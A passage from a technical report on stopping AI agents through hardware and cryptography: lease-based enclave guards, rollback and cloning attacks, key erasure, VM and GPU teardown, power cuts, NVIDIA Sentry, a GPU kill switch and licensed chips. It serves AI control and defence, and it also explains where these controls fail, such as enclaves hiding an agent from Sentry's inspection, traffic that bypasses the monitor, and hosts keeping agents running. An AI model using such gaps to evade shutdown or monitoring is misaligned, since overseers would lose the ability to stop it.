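The lease described above exists only in protected memory. When the enclave restarts, E returns to zero and the guard must send a new nonce, so the host cannot bring back an expired permission by restoring an old disk. Both of Petrie's designs offer a version of this protection. The security blocks in the chip start with no allowance each time they power on, and the firmware design can send the regulator a fresh random request at start-up instead of relying on a stored list of used licences. The drawback is that an accidental power cut also cancels the remaining permission.

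A guard that has to keep records across restarts can be attacked by rollback, in which the host restores an older saved state. Suppose the guard may sign at most 15 payments a day and keeps the running total in a sealed file. The host copies the file in the morning, lets the agent make 15 payments, then restarts the guard and supplies the morning's copy. The file is genuine, so the guard unseals it and allows another 15. A rollback could also erase the record that the authority had permanently banned the agent.

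A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can increase but never decrease or reset, can detect rollback. Each time the guard saves the file, it increases the counter and writes the new number in the file. When it restarts, it accepts the file only if the number in it matches the counter. If the morning's copy contains 207 and the counter is at 222, the guard refuses the copy.

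The file and the counter cannot change at exactly the same moment, which is another cause of false shutdowns. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a system that saves the file first. If the machine crashes before the counter increases, the numbers differ and the program cannot restart until someone repairs the mismatch. The system can also save time by increasing the counter once for several file updates, but a host can then roll back the latest group of updates until the counter increases. A guard with a payment limit should therefore wait for the counter to increase before it releases each signature.

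Hardware counters are slow, and some wear out. The table uses figures that Hartono and colleagues compiled. The last column assumes that a guard increases its counter every 20 seconds, or 4,320 times a day.

| Counter | Time per increase | Maximum number of increases | Lifetime at one every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | About 8 months |
| TPM | About 25 ms | 300,000–1.4 million | About 10 weeks to 11 months |
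| Protected storage on an eMMC memory card | About 20 ms | About 4.3 billion | More than 2,700 years |
| ROTE, with four servers | 1–3 ms | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Other measurements of Intel's counters are similar. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increases a second, or about 77 milliseconds each. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that these counters are not available for SGX in the cloud, so they are no longer much use to cloud customers.

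ROTE replaces the hardware counter with a group of enclaves on different machines, each keeping a copy of the number in memory. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains that every read and every increase requires a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, so a restarted guard that queries a majority will reach at least one enclave holding the latest number. A related system, Nimble, stores a chain of hashes instead of a single number, which gives the guard a record of successive states. Nimble also lets operators replace members of the group, so the service can outlast its original servers.

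Replicated counters are fast and do not wear out, but an operator who controls most of the group could restart those enclaves together and erase the counter values from their memory. Briongos and colleagues add that someone could clone the enclaves during the group's setup unless a trusted administrator or other outside party supervises it. As with shared clocks, the group therefore needs members on machines that different organisations control.

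A guard with a lease may not need any of these services for this purpose. It already contacts the authority every 20 seconds, so the authority can keep the running total and the number of the latest file, and send both with its approvals. The guard could then enforce the payment limit after a restart without a hardware counter. It would have to report each payment before releasing its signature, which adds a network delay, but this arrangement needs no additional trusted party.

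Moving a guard to another server is also difficult, because its hardware counter stays behind. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes carrying over the old counter's value and adding it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero.

Operators sometimes have a good reason to restore an old state, such as repairing a damaged database, but most rollback protection would block this too. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that allows restores authorised by a policy and blocks others. For an agent's guard, the authority would need to control that policy. Otherwise, the host could get any rollback allowed by describing it as a repair.

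### Running several copies

A monotonic counter does not prevent the host from starting two guards at the same time. Although SGX prevents the host from copying a running enclave's memory into a new one, the host can load the same program again on the same machine. Both copies have the same identity, so if the first receives a key and seals it in a file, the second can open the file and read the key.

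Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to such cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters, which prevented rollback but not cloning. Databases did especially badly, because a host could send some users to one copy and others to another, so that the two groups saw different data. The analysis relied mainly on the applications' published designs.

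Cloning does not extend a lease. Each copy generates its own nonces, so an approval for one does not work in another. Once the authority stops signing, all the copies expire within the same 61 seconds. Until then, the copies can multiply the agent's work. Ten guards that each allow 15 payments can together approve 150 without any of them exceeding its limit.

The authority can restrict this by granting only one lease at a time for each agent. Trach and colleagues mention limiting the number of running enclaves as a use for trusted leases. Each guard would create a new key pair in memory when it starts and include the public key in its quote. If a guard with a different key requested a lease for the same agent, the authority would refuse until the first lease had certainly expired. A guard that restarts after a crash would have to wait up to 61 seconds. The guard must never seal its private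 key, because a clone could then unseal it and pass as the original.

Guards can also look for clones themselves, but only on the same machine. CloneBuster, an earlier system by Briongos and colleagues, fills certain parts of the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A second copy of the program uses the same parts of the cache and pushes out the first copy's data, which slows the reads. With a demanding program running in the background, CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99, where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms.

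One application in the survey, Proof of Luck, prevents clones by claiming every monotonic counter on the machine when it starts. A second copy cannot run because no counters are left, and neither can any other program on that machine that needs one.

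## Revoking permission and erasing the keys

When a lease runs out, the guard stops signing, but the signing key is still in its memory, the decrypted model is in the GPUs, and the agent's saved memory is on a disk. If the authority renews the lease by mistake, or somebody finds a flaw in the guard, the agent can resume where it stopped. Erasing the keys can prevent this, but only for work that needs those keys.

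### Refusing a key and destroying it

Revocation means refusing to release or accept a key in future. The authority might tell the key broker to withhold the key to the agent's weights, or tell a code repository to reject the agent's token. The key still exists, so the authority can reverse its decision. A service that is not notified of the revocation will keep accepting the token.

Zeroization destroys the key itself. The term comes from the rules for cryptographic modules, which are devices and programs that store and use keys. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the current US rules, known as FIPS 140-3, and relies on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 for the details. That standard defines zeroization as destroying stored data and unprotected security parameters so that nobody can retrieve or reuse them. These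 parameters include public values as well as critical ones, according to atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020). The guard's private signing key is critical because it must stay secret. The authority's public key is a public parameter, so it need not be secret, but the guard must stop anyone from replacing it.

A program that tries to erase a key can easily leave it in memory. Software that encrypts with AES-256 usually expands the 32-byte key into 240 bytes of working values, and the first 32 of those bytes are the key itself. A guard that overwrites only the original therefore leaves a usable copy. Compilers sometimes remove an instruction to overwrite memory that the program never reads again, and languages such as Python can copy a value to places the programmer does not control. The guard's developers need to test the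 compiled program, because an erasure written in the source code may never happen.

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the encryption key. According to the July 2025 public draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), this leaves only ciphertext on the device and typically takes a fraction of a second. An operator who has encrypted two terabytes of an agent's saved memory with AES-256 only has to destroy the 32-byte key. For rented cloud storage, this may be the only workable method, because the customer cannot reach the physical disks.

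The draft recommends cryptographic erasure only if the operator encrypted all the data before storing them, knows where the key is, and can erase that location. Every copy of the key must be erased, including backups and copies that a third party holds in escrow for emergencies. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that software encryption often leaves keys in the file system, where it is hard to confirm that every copy is gone. They also advise against relying on cryptographic erasure if someone turned on encryption when sensitive data was already on the device. NIST's notice of the final version, published that September, specifies ISO/IEC 19790 zeroization for the keys.

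### Why erasing the model's key leaves the agent running

The enclave needs the key that decrypts the weights only when it loads the model. Destroying every copy of that key therefore prevents the model from being loaded again, but a model that is already loaded can keep running, perhaps for months. Erasing the guard's signing key prevents the guard from signing anything more, but does not stop work that needs no signature.

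To stop the model as well, someone has to halt execution or take away M, the key that encrypts the enclave's memory. Without M, the processor would read meaningless data and the program would crash. However, AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) states that a protected machine's data are unencrypted in the processor's caches and write buffers, so a complete shutdown has to clear those too. M also does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, where most of a large model is.

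### Ending a protected virtual machine

On Intel and AMD processors, the command that destroys a protected virtual machine belongs to the hypervisor. In TDX, the hypervisor uses an instruction called SEAMCALL to request functions from Intel's TDX module. The functions below come from the module's specification, by Intel (2026), and developers on the Linux kernel mailing list (2024) discussed how Linux should use them:

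1. The hypervisor stops running the machine's virtual processors and calls TDH.VP.FLUSH for each one, which clears its cached state.
2. It calls TDH.MNG.VPFLUSHDONE to check that it has flushed all of them.
3. It calls TDH.PHYMEM.CACHE.WB to write the contents of the caches back to encrypted memory. The module may stop partway through, so the Linux code by Yamahata repeats the call until it finishes.
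4. It calls TDH.MNG.KEY.FREEID, which frees the number that selects this machine's memory key.
5. It takes back the memory with TDH.PHYMEM.PAGE.RECLAIM, and Linux then overwrites each page. If Linux cannot reclaim a control page, it abandons that page because it can no longer use it safely.

Step 4 is the most important because, according to a developer on the Linux kernel mailing list, Linux has to treat the virtual processors as able to run while the key's number is still assigned. Intel describes the call as marking the number free, which doesn't guarantee that the key is erased. The hypervisor has to configure a new key before another protected machine can use the same number, so the old key should be gone by then at the latest.

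Intel lists no function that software inside the virtual machine can call to destroy the machine. A guard can ask the host to shut the machine down, but a hostile host can ignore the request.

The host can also end every protected machine on the server at once by reinitialising the TDX module or loading a new one, which makes the machines' memory inaccessible. Intel also describes a third way to restart the module, an update that preserves their memory, after which the agent carries on. An authority told only that the host has "replaced the TDX module" should therefore ask which procedure the host used.

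AMD's command is SNP_DECOMMISSION, which the hypervisor sends to the processor's security firmware. The firmware marks the virtual machine's address space identifier (ASID), the number that selects its memory key, as not runnable. It also makes unusable the context page, where it keeps the machine's keys and settings. None of the checks in the specification requires approval from the virtual machine.

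The hypervisor must then run the WBINVD instruction on every core that the machine used, followed by the SNP_DF_FLUSH command, to clear the unencrypted data from the caches and write buffers. The firmware will not activate another protected machine until this is done. But nothing forces the host to flush the caches if it never starts another protected machine.

AMD does not say that SNP_DECOMMISSION erases the memory key from the memory controller. It says that SNP_SHUTDOWN_EX does, but that command turns off the whole SEV-SNP system. It works only if no protected machine is using a key and no flush is outstanding, so the host would first have to end every other customer's protected machine. Without a shutdown, the old key should disappear when the hypervisor assigns the same ASID to a new machine, because the firmware then installs the new machine's key in that slot.

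Stopping an agent depends more on preventing its virtual machine from running than on erasing the machine's key. After the host decommissions the machine, the hypervisor has no command to restore it, and a new context page gets a new random memory key. The leftover key would help only someone who could extract it from the processor and had kept a copy of the encrypted memory.

AMD's memory key does not protect pages that the hypervisor moves out to disk. The firmware encrypts those pages with a separate offline encryption key, which is part of the machine's context. An approved migration agent can carry this key and the pages to another server, where the pages would remain readable even after the memory key on the first server was destroyed. If the machine starts without a migration agent, AMD's firmware will not export the machine's context.

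Cutting the power also destroys the memory keys in both designs. If a hostile host controls the power, the authority has to rely on the guard and expiry.

### Clearing the GPUs

Ending the virtual machine does not clear the GPUs' memory. Forough and colleagues point out that this memory holds a model's weights, its intermediate results and its KV cache, which stores what the model has computed from the text so far. A conversation in progress could therefore remain there along with the model.

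If the GPU encrypted its memory with a temporary key, discarding that key would make the contents unreadable at once. It is unclear from published accounts whether the GPU does this. NVIDIA describes workloads on both its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as "memory-encrypted", which could mean the CPU's memory, the GPU's, or both. Other accounts conflict, so a shutdown plan should assume that GPU memory is unencrypted.

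The H100 depends on scrubbing, which means overwriting the old contents of its memory. After a customer's virtual machine shuts down, the host resets the GPU. As the GPU restarts, its firmware scrubs the memory and sets up the firewall before it lets anyone connect. The next customer should find nothing of the previous customer's model.

But the host triggers the reset. If it ends the virtual machine and leaves the GPU alone, the weights can stay in GPU memory as long as the GPU has power. The host would still find them hard to use, because the keys for communicating with the GPU were in the virtual machine's memory and the firewall blocks direct access. The authority then relies on the firewall instead of erasure, so a flaw in the firewall could expose the weights.

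### The order of a shutdown

Doing these things in the wrong order can undo them. If the host ends the virtual machine while the broker still approves it, the provider's management software may restart it and fetch the keys again. If the host resets the GPUs while the agent is still running, the agent can load the weights back into them. For an agent with its own model and a separate guard, this order avoids both problems:

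1. The authority stops renewing the lease and tells the broker to refuse all requests for the agent's keys. It also asks outside services to reject the agent's credentials.
2. The host turns off automatic restarts and migration.
3. The guard refuses new requests and starts the agent's shutdown routine, such as handing a cooling system over to a simpler program.
4. The guard erases its signing key and any other keys in its memory, and produces a quote saying so.
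5. The host ends the agent's virtual machine and flushes the caches.
6. The host resets the GPUs, which scrubs their memory.
7. Investigators copy any logs and saved memory that they need.
8. The broker's operator deletes the keys to the weights and saved memory, along with every backup of those keys.

The guard can erase its signing key early because the key is easy to replace. If the stop was a mistake, the guard generates a new key pair and the repository accepts the new public key. But erasing the last copy of the key to the agent's saved memory permanently destroys the record of what the agent did, which may be the best evidence available after an incident. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise consulting the people responsible for record retention before erasing anything.

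If the host is hostile, steps 2, 5 and 6 may never happen, and step 3 or 4 will fail without processor time for the guard. A guard that cannot run also cannot sign, so the agent's signatures stop either way. But the key would remain in the guard's encrypted memory, where the host could try to extract it by attacking the hardware.

The table lists the places where the agent, or the means to restart it, can survive.

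| Place | What can survive there | What closes it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor memory | The running control program, open sessions and decrypted keys | Ending the virtual machine and flushing the caches, or cutting the power | The host, or whoever controls the power |
| GPU memory | Decrypted weights and the current conversation | A reset that scrubs the memory | The host |
| Sealed disk | Saved memory, working keys and copies of the agent | Destroying an outside key that the enclave needs, or else every copy of the sealed file | The broker's operator, or everyone who has a copy |
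| Key broker | Keys to the weights and saved memory | Refusing requests, then deleting the keys and any keys that decrypt them | The broker's operator |
| Backups | Old disk images and forgotten copies of keys | Deleting every copy of the key, including those in escrow | Everyone who runs a backup |
| Another enclave | A second running agent with keys of its own | Expiry of its lease, then the same shutdown on its server | The authority and the other host |

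Overwriting the guard's copy of a sealing key does not lock a sealed disk for good, because the hardware can regenerate the key. If the host starts the same software on the same chip, that software can request the key again and open the disk.

On AMD processors, a protected machine can instead request keys derived from a root key that the firmware generates randomly at launch. An ordinary restart produces a new root key, so keys derived from the old one are lost unless a migration agent supplied the old root key and can supply it again. A key from the broker is therefore a better choice for data that must survive an accidental crash. If an agent has already sealed its working key with the chip's secret, the authority has to find every copy of the sealed file or take control of the processor.

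### Modules that erase their keys when opened

An enclave runs on an ordinary server, and opening the server's case erases nothing. Banks and certificate authorities often keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules that respond to tampering. Sensors and fine conductive meshes surround the circuits, and a battery keeps the sensors and meshes working when the module is unplugged. If someone drills through the mesh or opens the cover, the module erases its keys.

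The certification rules for cryptographic modules have four levels. At level 3, a module with a removable cover must zeroize its keys when someone opens it. Level 4 requires protection around the whole module and against unusual temperatures and voltages that an attacker might use to disturb it. Zeroization at that level must be immediate and impossible to interrupt. An enclave cannot meet this requirement, because the host can pause it just before it erases a key.

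A module that erases its keys when opened suits the guard's signing key, because it can do so without a network or the host. The owner of the data centre could destroy the key by opening the module, but that would only stop the agent.

Erasing the key when the module is opened does not help against an owner who leaves it closed. The host can keep sending the module documents to sign without triggering a sensor. The module therefore has to enforce the lease itself, or accept requests only from an attested guard that does. If the module instead protects the key to the weights, erasing that key prevents only the next start. A failed battery or a cooling fault might also erase the key and cause a false shutdown. A backup key can guard against this, but it would give the agent's owner another copy to restore.

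### Proving that a key is gone

In step 4, the guard produces evidence after it has erased its key. It can do this because the hardware's certified key signs the quote, so the guard does not need its own. The authority sends a fresh nonce, and the guard supplies

REPORTDATA = SHA-512(nonce ‖ "erased" ‖ public key)

where the public key identifies the private key that it destroyed. The authority already knows the guard's measurement from an approved version of the program. If that version produces this value only after overwriting the key, and nobody has changed it since launch, the quote shows that the erasing code ran.

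A quote showing that the guard erased its key does not show that the erased copy was the only one. Suppose the guard had a flaw last month that let the agent copy the key to a file. Today's quote would be the same whether or not the agent had used the flaw, and erasing the guard's copy would leave the file intact. The authority can make an earlier copy unlikely only by controlling the key from creation to erasure. If the guard generated the key inside the enclave, and its measured program has no function for exporting or sealing it, a copy could come only from a flaw or an attack. The key to a model's weights never meets this standard, because the owner created it outside the enclave and probably still has it.

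The virtual machine also has to request the quote before it is destroyed, so the quote cannot prove that the destruction happened. AMD's firmware returns a success code to the hypervisor when it completes SNP_DECOMMISSION, but a hostile host could claim to have received that code without sending the command.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), by Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik, describes a way to clean small devices, such as wireless sensors, that have no trusted hardware for attestation and might contain malicious software. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its entire writable memory, and the device has to send the same data back. To store all of it, the device must overwrite whatever was there before. A small program in the device's read-only memory runs the procedure.

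The proof works by counting bits. Suppose the device can store n bits and secretly keeps k bits of its old contents. It has room for only n − k bits of the random data, so it has to guess the rest, and its chance of answering correctly is at most

2⁻ᵏ

A device that tried to keep a 256-bit key would have one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of returning the random data correctly. Perito and Tsudik also describe a version in which the device returns a short cryptographic code calculated from the data, instead of all the data. The last part of the data is the key for this calculation, so the device cannot start calculating early and discard the data as they arrive.

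The verifier has to know n, and the device must have no outside help during the test. These conditions are realistic for a sensor on a workbench whose radio link the verifier controls, but not for a server whose owner wants to keep the agent. The eight GPUs in Asad and Grunseid's machine have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory, and a link of 10 gigabits per second could fill them with random data in about 20 minutes. But the owner could store the random data on an extra disk or another server and return it correctly without erasing the model.

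A proof of this kind might be practical for a small sealed module with a fixed amount of memory, if the authority could disconnect it from everything else during the test. Even then, a module that had sent its key to another machine before the test would pass.

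## Stopping the agent with hardware outside the enclave

If a hostile host refuses to end an agent's virtual machine, the guard's lease still blocks new signatures, but the agent can keep computing with whatever is in its memory. Stopping it requires control over hardware outside the enclave.

The simplest way to stop an agent from outside the enclave is to cut the power or have a cooperative host end the virtual machine. NVIDIA's Sentry, announced in September 2026, monitors agents from a separate processor on the server's network card and can cut them off. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a switch on the GPU that turns off computation when a coded message arrives. Petrie's licensing designs apply a lease to a whole AI chip, which stops working without a recent licence.

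| Design | What it stops | Who triggers it | What it relies on | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power control or host teardown | Everything on the circuit, or one virtual machine | Whoever controls the supply or the hypervisor | Control of the site, including its backup power | Everyday practice |
| Sentry | The agent's network traffic, including requests to its model | Rules set by the data centre's operator | The operator and NVIDIA's network processor | Announced product |
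| Forzani's switch | Computation on one GPU | An outside monitor with a secret key | The secrecy of that key, and a way to deliver the message | Simulated circuit |
| Petrie's licences | Computation on one chip | An authority that withholds the next licence | The chip's maker and the authority's signing key | Published design |

### Cutting the power

Cutting the power stops any program, including one in an enclave, and no flaw in the processor's security can prevent that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists cutting power among the ways a country could show others that it had stopped training large models. An operator could disconnect a whole data centre or only certain servers or chips.

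Shutting down a data centre by cutting its power requires cutting off its backup supply too. Large sites have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through a power failure, so if an authority persuades the electricity company to disconnect the site, it may just switch to its generators. The authority could check the shutdown from outside by measuring how much power the site draws, and possibly with thermal cameras, but it would also need to know how much electricity the site can generate itself.

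Unplugging particular servers leaves the rest of the site running but is harder to confirm than cutting power to the whole site. A server with eight GPUs draws roughly 10 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of the supply to a 100-megawatt data centre, so normal variation in power use would easily hide the drop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests cameras or physical inspections, which require access to the building.

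A power cut also affects everyone else who uses the hardware, so the same paper recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, but this would not protect other agents. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that one rack of NVIDIA's Vera processors can support more than 11,000 agent environments at once, so cutting its power to stop one agent could stop thousands of others. A cooperative host can instead end a single virtual machine, if it knows which one contains the agent.

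A sudden power cut gives the guard no time to hand control of a cooling system, for example, to a simpler program, or to produce a quote showing that it erased its key. The agent's files also survive on disk, so the key broker should already be refusing to release keys to the agent when the power returns.

### How Sentry monitors an agent

Sentry is part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA (2026) introduced on 28 September 2026. The platform also includes OpenShell, open-source software that controls what an agent can access. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel systems, but Sentry needs supported NVIDIA hardware.

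OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and processes it can use. NVIDIA says the agent has no access to anything by default, and the operator grants permissions for its declared task. A gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies. A separate supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests and controls its access to credentials.

OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal verification to check that a policy stays within limits set by the organisation. Suppose a company forbids its maintenance agent from publishing software, but an engineer writes a policy that would allow it. The prover should detect the conflict before the agent starts. It cannot predict whether the agent will misuse a permission the company allows.

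An agent that escapes its sandbox and takes over the server's operating system might be able to interfere with OpenShell. Sentry therefore runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent runs on the server's main processor and the DPU sits on the server's only path to the AI model. Sentry handles a request to the model roughly as follows:

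1. The agent sends an encrypted request, which reaches a proxy on the DPU called DOCA Tower.
2. The proxy ends the encrypted connection, so it can read the request.
3. A second program, DOCA Argus, inspects parts of the server's memory and supplies information about the software that sent the request.
4. The proxy compares the request and this information with the operator's rules. A rule might, for example, require the hash of the agent's container to match an approved value.
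5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy forwards it to the model. Otherwise, Sentry can block the request or quarantine the agent.

The operator can add AI models that look for unusual behaviour in the agent's communications. These models can check messages before the proxy forwards them, or check the traffic separately while the agent continues working.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry can respond to a violation by blocking access to resources or interrupting an agent's communications. If an agent's model runs elsewhere, losing the connection has much the same effect as losing the credential for the model service. The agent gets no more decisions from the model, but its control program and scripts keep running.

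### How fast Sentry can stop an agent

NVIDIA claims in its October press release that Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its software boundary. Hardwareluxx and Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* both attribute the figure to NVIDIA, and neither reports an independent test.

The starting point matters more than the exact number, because the few milliseconds are counted from when Sentry detects a violation, which could be hours after the agent first did something harmful. The figure also leaves out the time a person needs to notice a problem and change the policy.

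The delay would matter if Sentry examined the traffic separately, but not if the proxy checked each request before forwarding it, because a forbidden request would then never leave the server. NVIDIA says its DPU can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, 100 megabytes could leave the server in a millisecond.

Argus may also depend on another system to respond. According to Lockwood's notes on a storage product that uses the same DPU, Argus inspects the host's memory and reports to an external security platform. Any delay while that platform selects a response adds to the time needed to stop the agent.

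Lockwood also gives a reason to be cautious about partners' announcements. MinIO, a storage company, said it would use NVIDIA's DOCA Vault to enforce security on requests made through S3, a common interface for cloud storage. Lockwood says Vault works only with files and does not support S3. He helped create the security architecture of another NVIDIA partner, so he has an interest in the matter, but the companies could easily confirm or correct his claim.

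Even if Sentry responds as fast as NVIDIA claims, it first has to recognise the violation. Gulf News describes it as a safety net that enforces predetermined boundaries, not a universal off switch. If the maintenance agent is allowed to publish software, it might publish a harmful release without breaking any rule. Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, since this depends on the rules and the monitoring models.

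Sentry also has to be on the path the agent uses. According to WWT, a systems integrator, traffic between GPUs in the same rack travels over NVIDIA's NVLink without passing through a DPU. Training traffic on NVIDIA's InfiniBand network also bypasses the BlueField-4, although Argus can collect information about it. NVIDIA's reference design avoids this problem for requests to a model by putting the DPU between the agent's server and the model. If an operator ran the agent and the model on the same server, traffic between them might never reach the DPU.

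Sentry is most useful when the operator wants to stop the agent and the agent has compromised the server's software. An operator who wants the agent to keep running can write rules that allow it. A regulator would therefore have to control those rules, verify the DPU's software, and prevent the operator from giving the agent another network connection. The regulator could also require the operator to renew a lease on the DPU, which would drop the agent's traffic when the lease expired. The lease would limit the agent's communications without relying on the host's main processor, but NVIDIA's design does not include one.

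### Why memory inspection conflicts with an enclave

According to NVIDIA's documentation for the earlier BlueField-3, Argus examines specific parts of the server's RAM. This works for an ordinary virtual machine, but a network card cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. There, Argus could examine only the host's software and any memory pages that the virtual machine shares.

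An agent's operator could therefore use an enclave to avoid this part of Sentry's monitoring. To allow inspection, the virtual machine would have to share its memory with the DPU, which would add the DPU and its software to the trusted computing base. If the guard ran in the same virtual machine, a compromised DPU could also read the guard's signing key.

Putting only the guard in an enclave avoids some of this conflict. The agent can run in an ordinary virtual machine, where Argus can inspect it, and request signatures from the guard. The signing key stays hidden from the host, but the host can copy the agent's saved memory and any credentials or model weights stored with it. This arrangement therefore suits an agent that cannot do serious harm without the guard's key.

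Sentry's proxy can also conflict with remote attestation. Suppose the agent's enclave connects to a model in another enclave and checks its quote, which is bound to the model service's public key. To read the messages, the proxy has to replace that key with its own. The agent's enclave then detects a mismatch, just as it would if a malicious host had intercepted the connection.

The enclave could accept the proxy as an approved recipient, but it would then have to trust the proxy with the unencrypted messages. Even if the proxy can't read the messages, the DPU can still detect where the traffic is going and how much there is. It can also drop all the traffic, which is enough for an authority that already knows which enclave it wants to cut off.

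### A switch inside the GPU

Forzani's Princeton senior thesis moves the switch from the network into the GPU. A trusted monitor outside the chip decides when to stop the AI model and creates a 64-byte trigger. A small module on the chip monitors data moving from the GPU's cache to its memory. When the trigger passes, the module checks it with a secret key stored on the chip and stops or slows the GPU's computation.

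The trigger uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard encryption method that also reveals whether anyone has changed the message. A counter prevents anyone from reusing a recorded trigger. Software on the server has no interface for turning the module off, and neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect it observing the data.

Checking a trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or slightly less than a millionth of a second on a GPU that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second. This excludes the monitor's decision and the delivery of the message, which would take up nearly all the time needed to stop the agent.

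The cryptographic module would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area. For a rough comparison, a millionth of the transistors in an 80-billion-transistor GPU is 80,000. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, although a manufacturer would still have to connect the module to the chip's memory system and test the result.

Forzani tested the design at the register-transfer level, a detailed description of a circuit that engineers can simulate before manufacturing it. The tests used two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted valid triggers, rejected old ones, and switched the GPU's state as intended. These results support the circuit's basic logic, but they are much weaker evidence about how it would perform in a commercial GPU with many memory channels or under physical attack.

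Delivering the trigger is harder, because it has to enter the GPU's memory as data, and the host can filter that data to keep the agent running. Forzani tries to hide the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences. Each sentence's embedding, the list of numbers an AI model uses to represent its meaning, carries part of the trigger. To recover the trigger, a program on the GPU has to run a complete language model over the sentences.

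Forzani found two ways to detect this. The sentences look unusual when another language model measures how predictable their words are, and the decoding program uses the GPU differently from a normal AI model. A host could therefore discard the sentences or refuse to run the decoder. Hiding a stop message better makes it harder to block, but a host can still block it without recognising it by blocking every unapproved input.

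The monitor creates triggers with the same secret key that the chip uses to check them, so anyone who extracts the key from the chip can forge triggers. Since triggers switch the GPU's state, a forged one might turn a stopped GPU back on. If a manufacturer put the same key in thousands of GPUs, an attacker would need to extract it only once to forge triggers for all of them.

Slowing a GPU down can be less disruptive than switching it off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a shutdown is too drastic for some threats and interrupts other work on the same system. It proposes chips that normally run AI models at full speed but can slow them when necessary. This would give people more time to respond to an agent that needs many steps to do harm. It would help less against an agent that needs only one more short request to make a payment, because even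 at 1 percent of normal speed, a request that usually takes half a second would finish in 50 seconds.

### Licences enforced by firmware

If a chip needs regular licences to keep running, the authority doesn't have to deliver a stop command, because it can stop the chip by withholding the next licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that licensing can work on machines without an internet connection, because someone can bring the licences to the site. It describes the licences as a "pause button" for AI development.

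Petrie's 2024 design would have used firmware to add licences to existing chips. The regulator signs a licence, which is a small file that names a chip and gives it a number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost six days at 2 billion cycles per second. The chip subtracts cycles as it runs and halts when none are left, unless it has another valid licence.

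The design depends on the chip accepting only recent firmware signed by its manufacturer. Otherwise, the owner could install an old version that does not check licences. NVIDIA's public documents suggested that the H100 already had this protection. But if the manufacturer released a flawed version, owners could exploit the flaw indefinitely by refusing later updates.

The chip also needs to record which licences it has used. It could do this with eFuses, tiny components that it can change only once, but Petrie expected a chip to have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, a chip that runs continuously for five years would need licences lasting about 18 days each, which is a long time to wait for an agent to stop. Requesting a new licence from the regulator at every start-up avoids this limit but requires more communication.

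Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and that manufacturers could deploy a firmware version within a year. The main weakness was that if the chip relies on a single circuit to count cycles and a single mechanism to halt it, an attacker can keep using the chip by physically disabling either one.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design addresses this weakness by putting thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to the first bit of an address. If enough blocks stop, the chip produces faulty results or none.

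To request a licence, a block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it to the authority through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance. If *a* is the current allowance and *g* is the number of operations that the licence grants, the block follows these rules:

- at power-on, a = 0
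- after a valid licence, a becomes a + g
- after each operation, a becomes a − 1
- when a = 0, the block stops

The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie assumes that a million chips with a thousand blocks each use two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion old licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches the nonce in any of them is about 1 in 10²⁶.

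Because the licence limits the number of operations rather than the time, the host cannot extend it by tampering with a clock. But an owner who uses a chip for only a tenth of the day can make a one-day allowance last ten days, as long as the chip stays switched on. An owner could also stockpile allowances unless the authority limits how many licences it grants.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie starts with a known circuit for checking signatures that uses about 9,000 logic gates, and rounds its size up to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the calculation is

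10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

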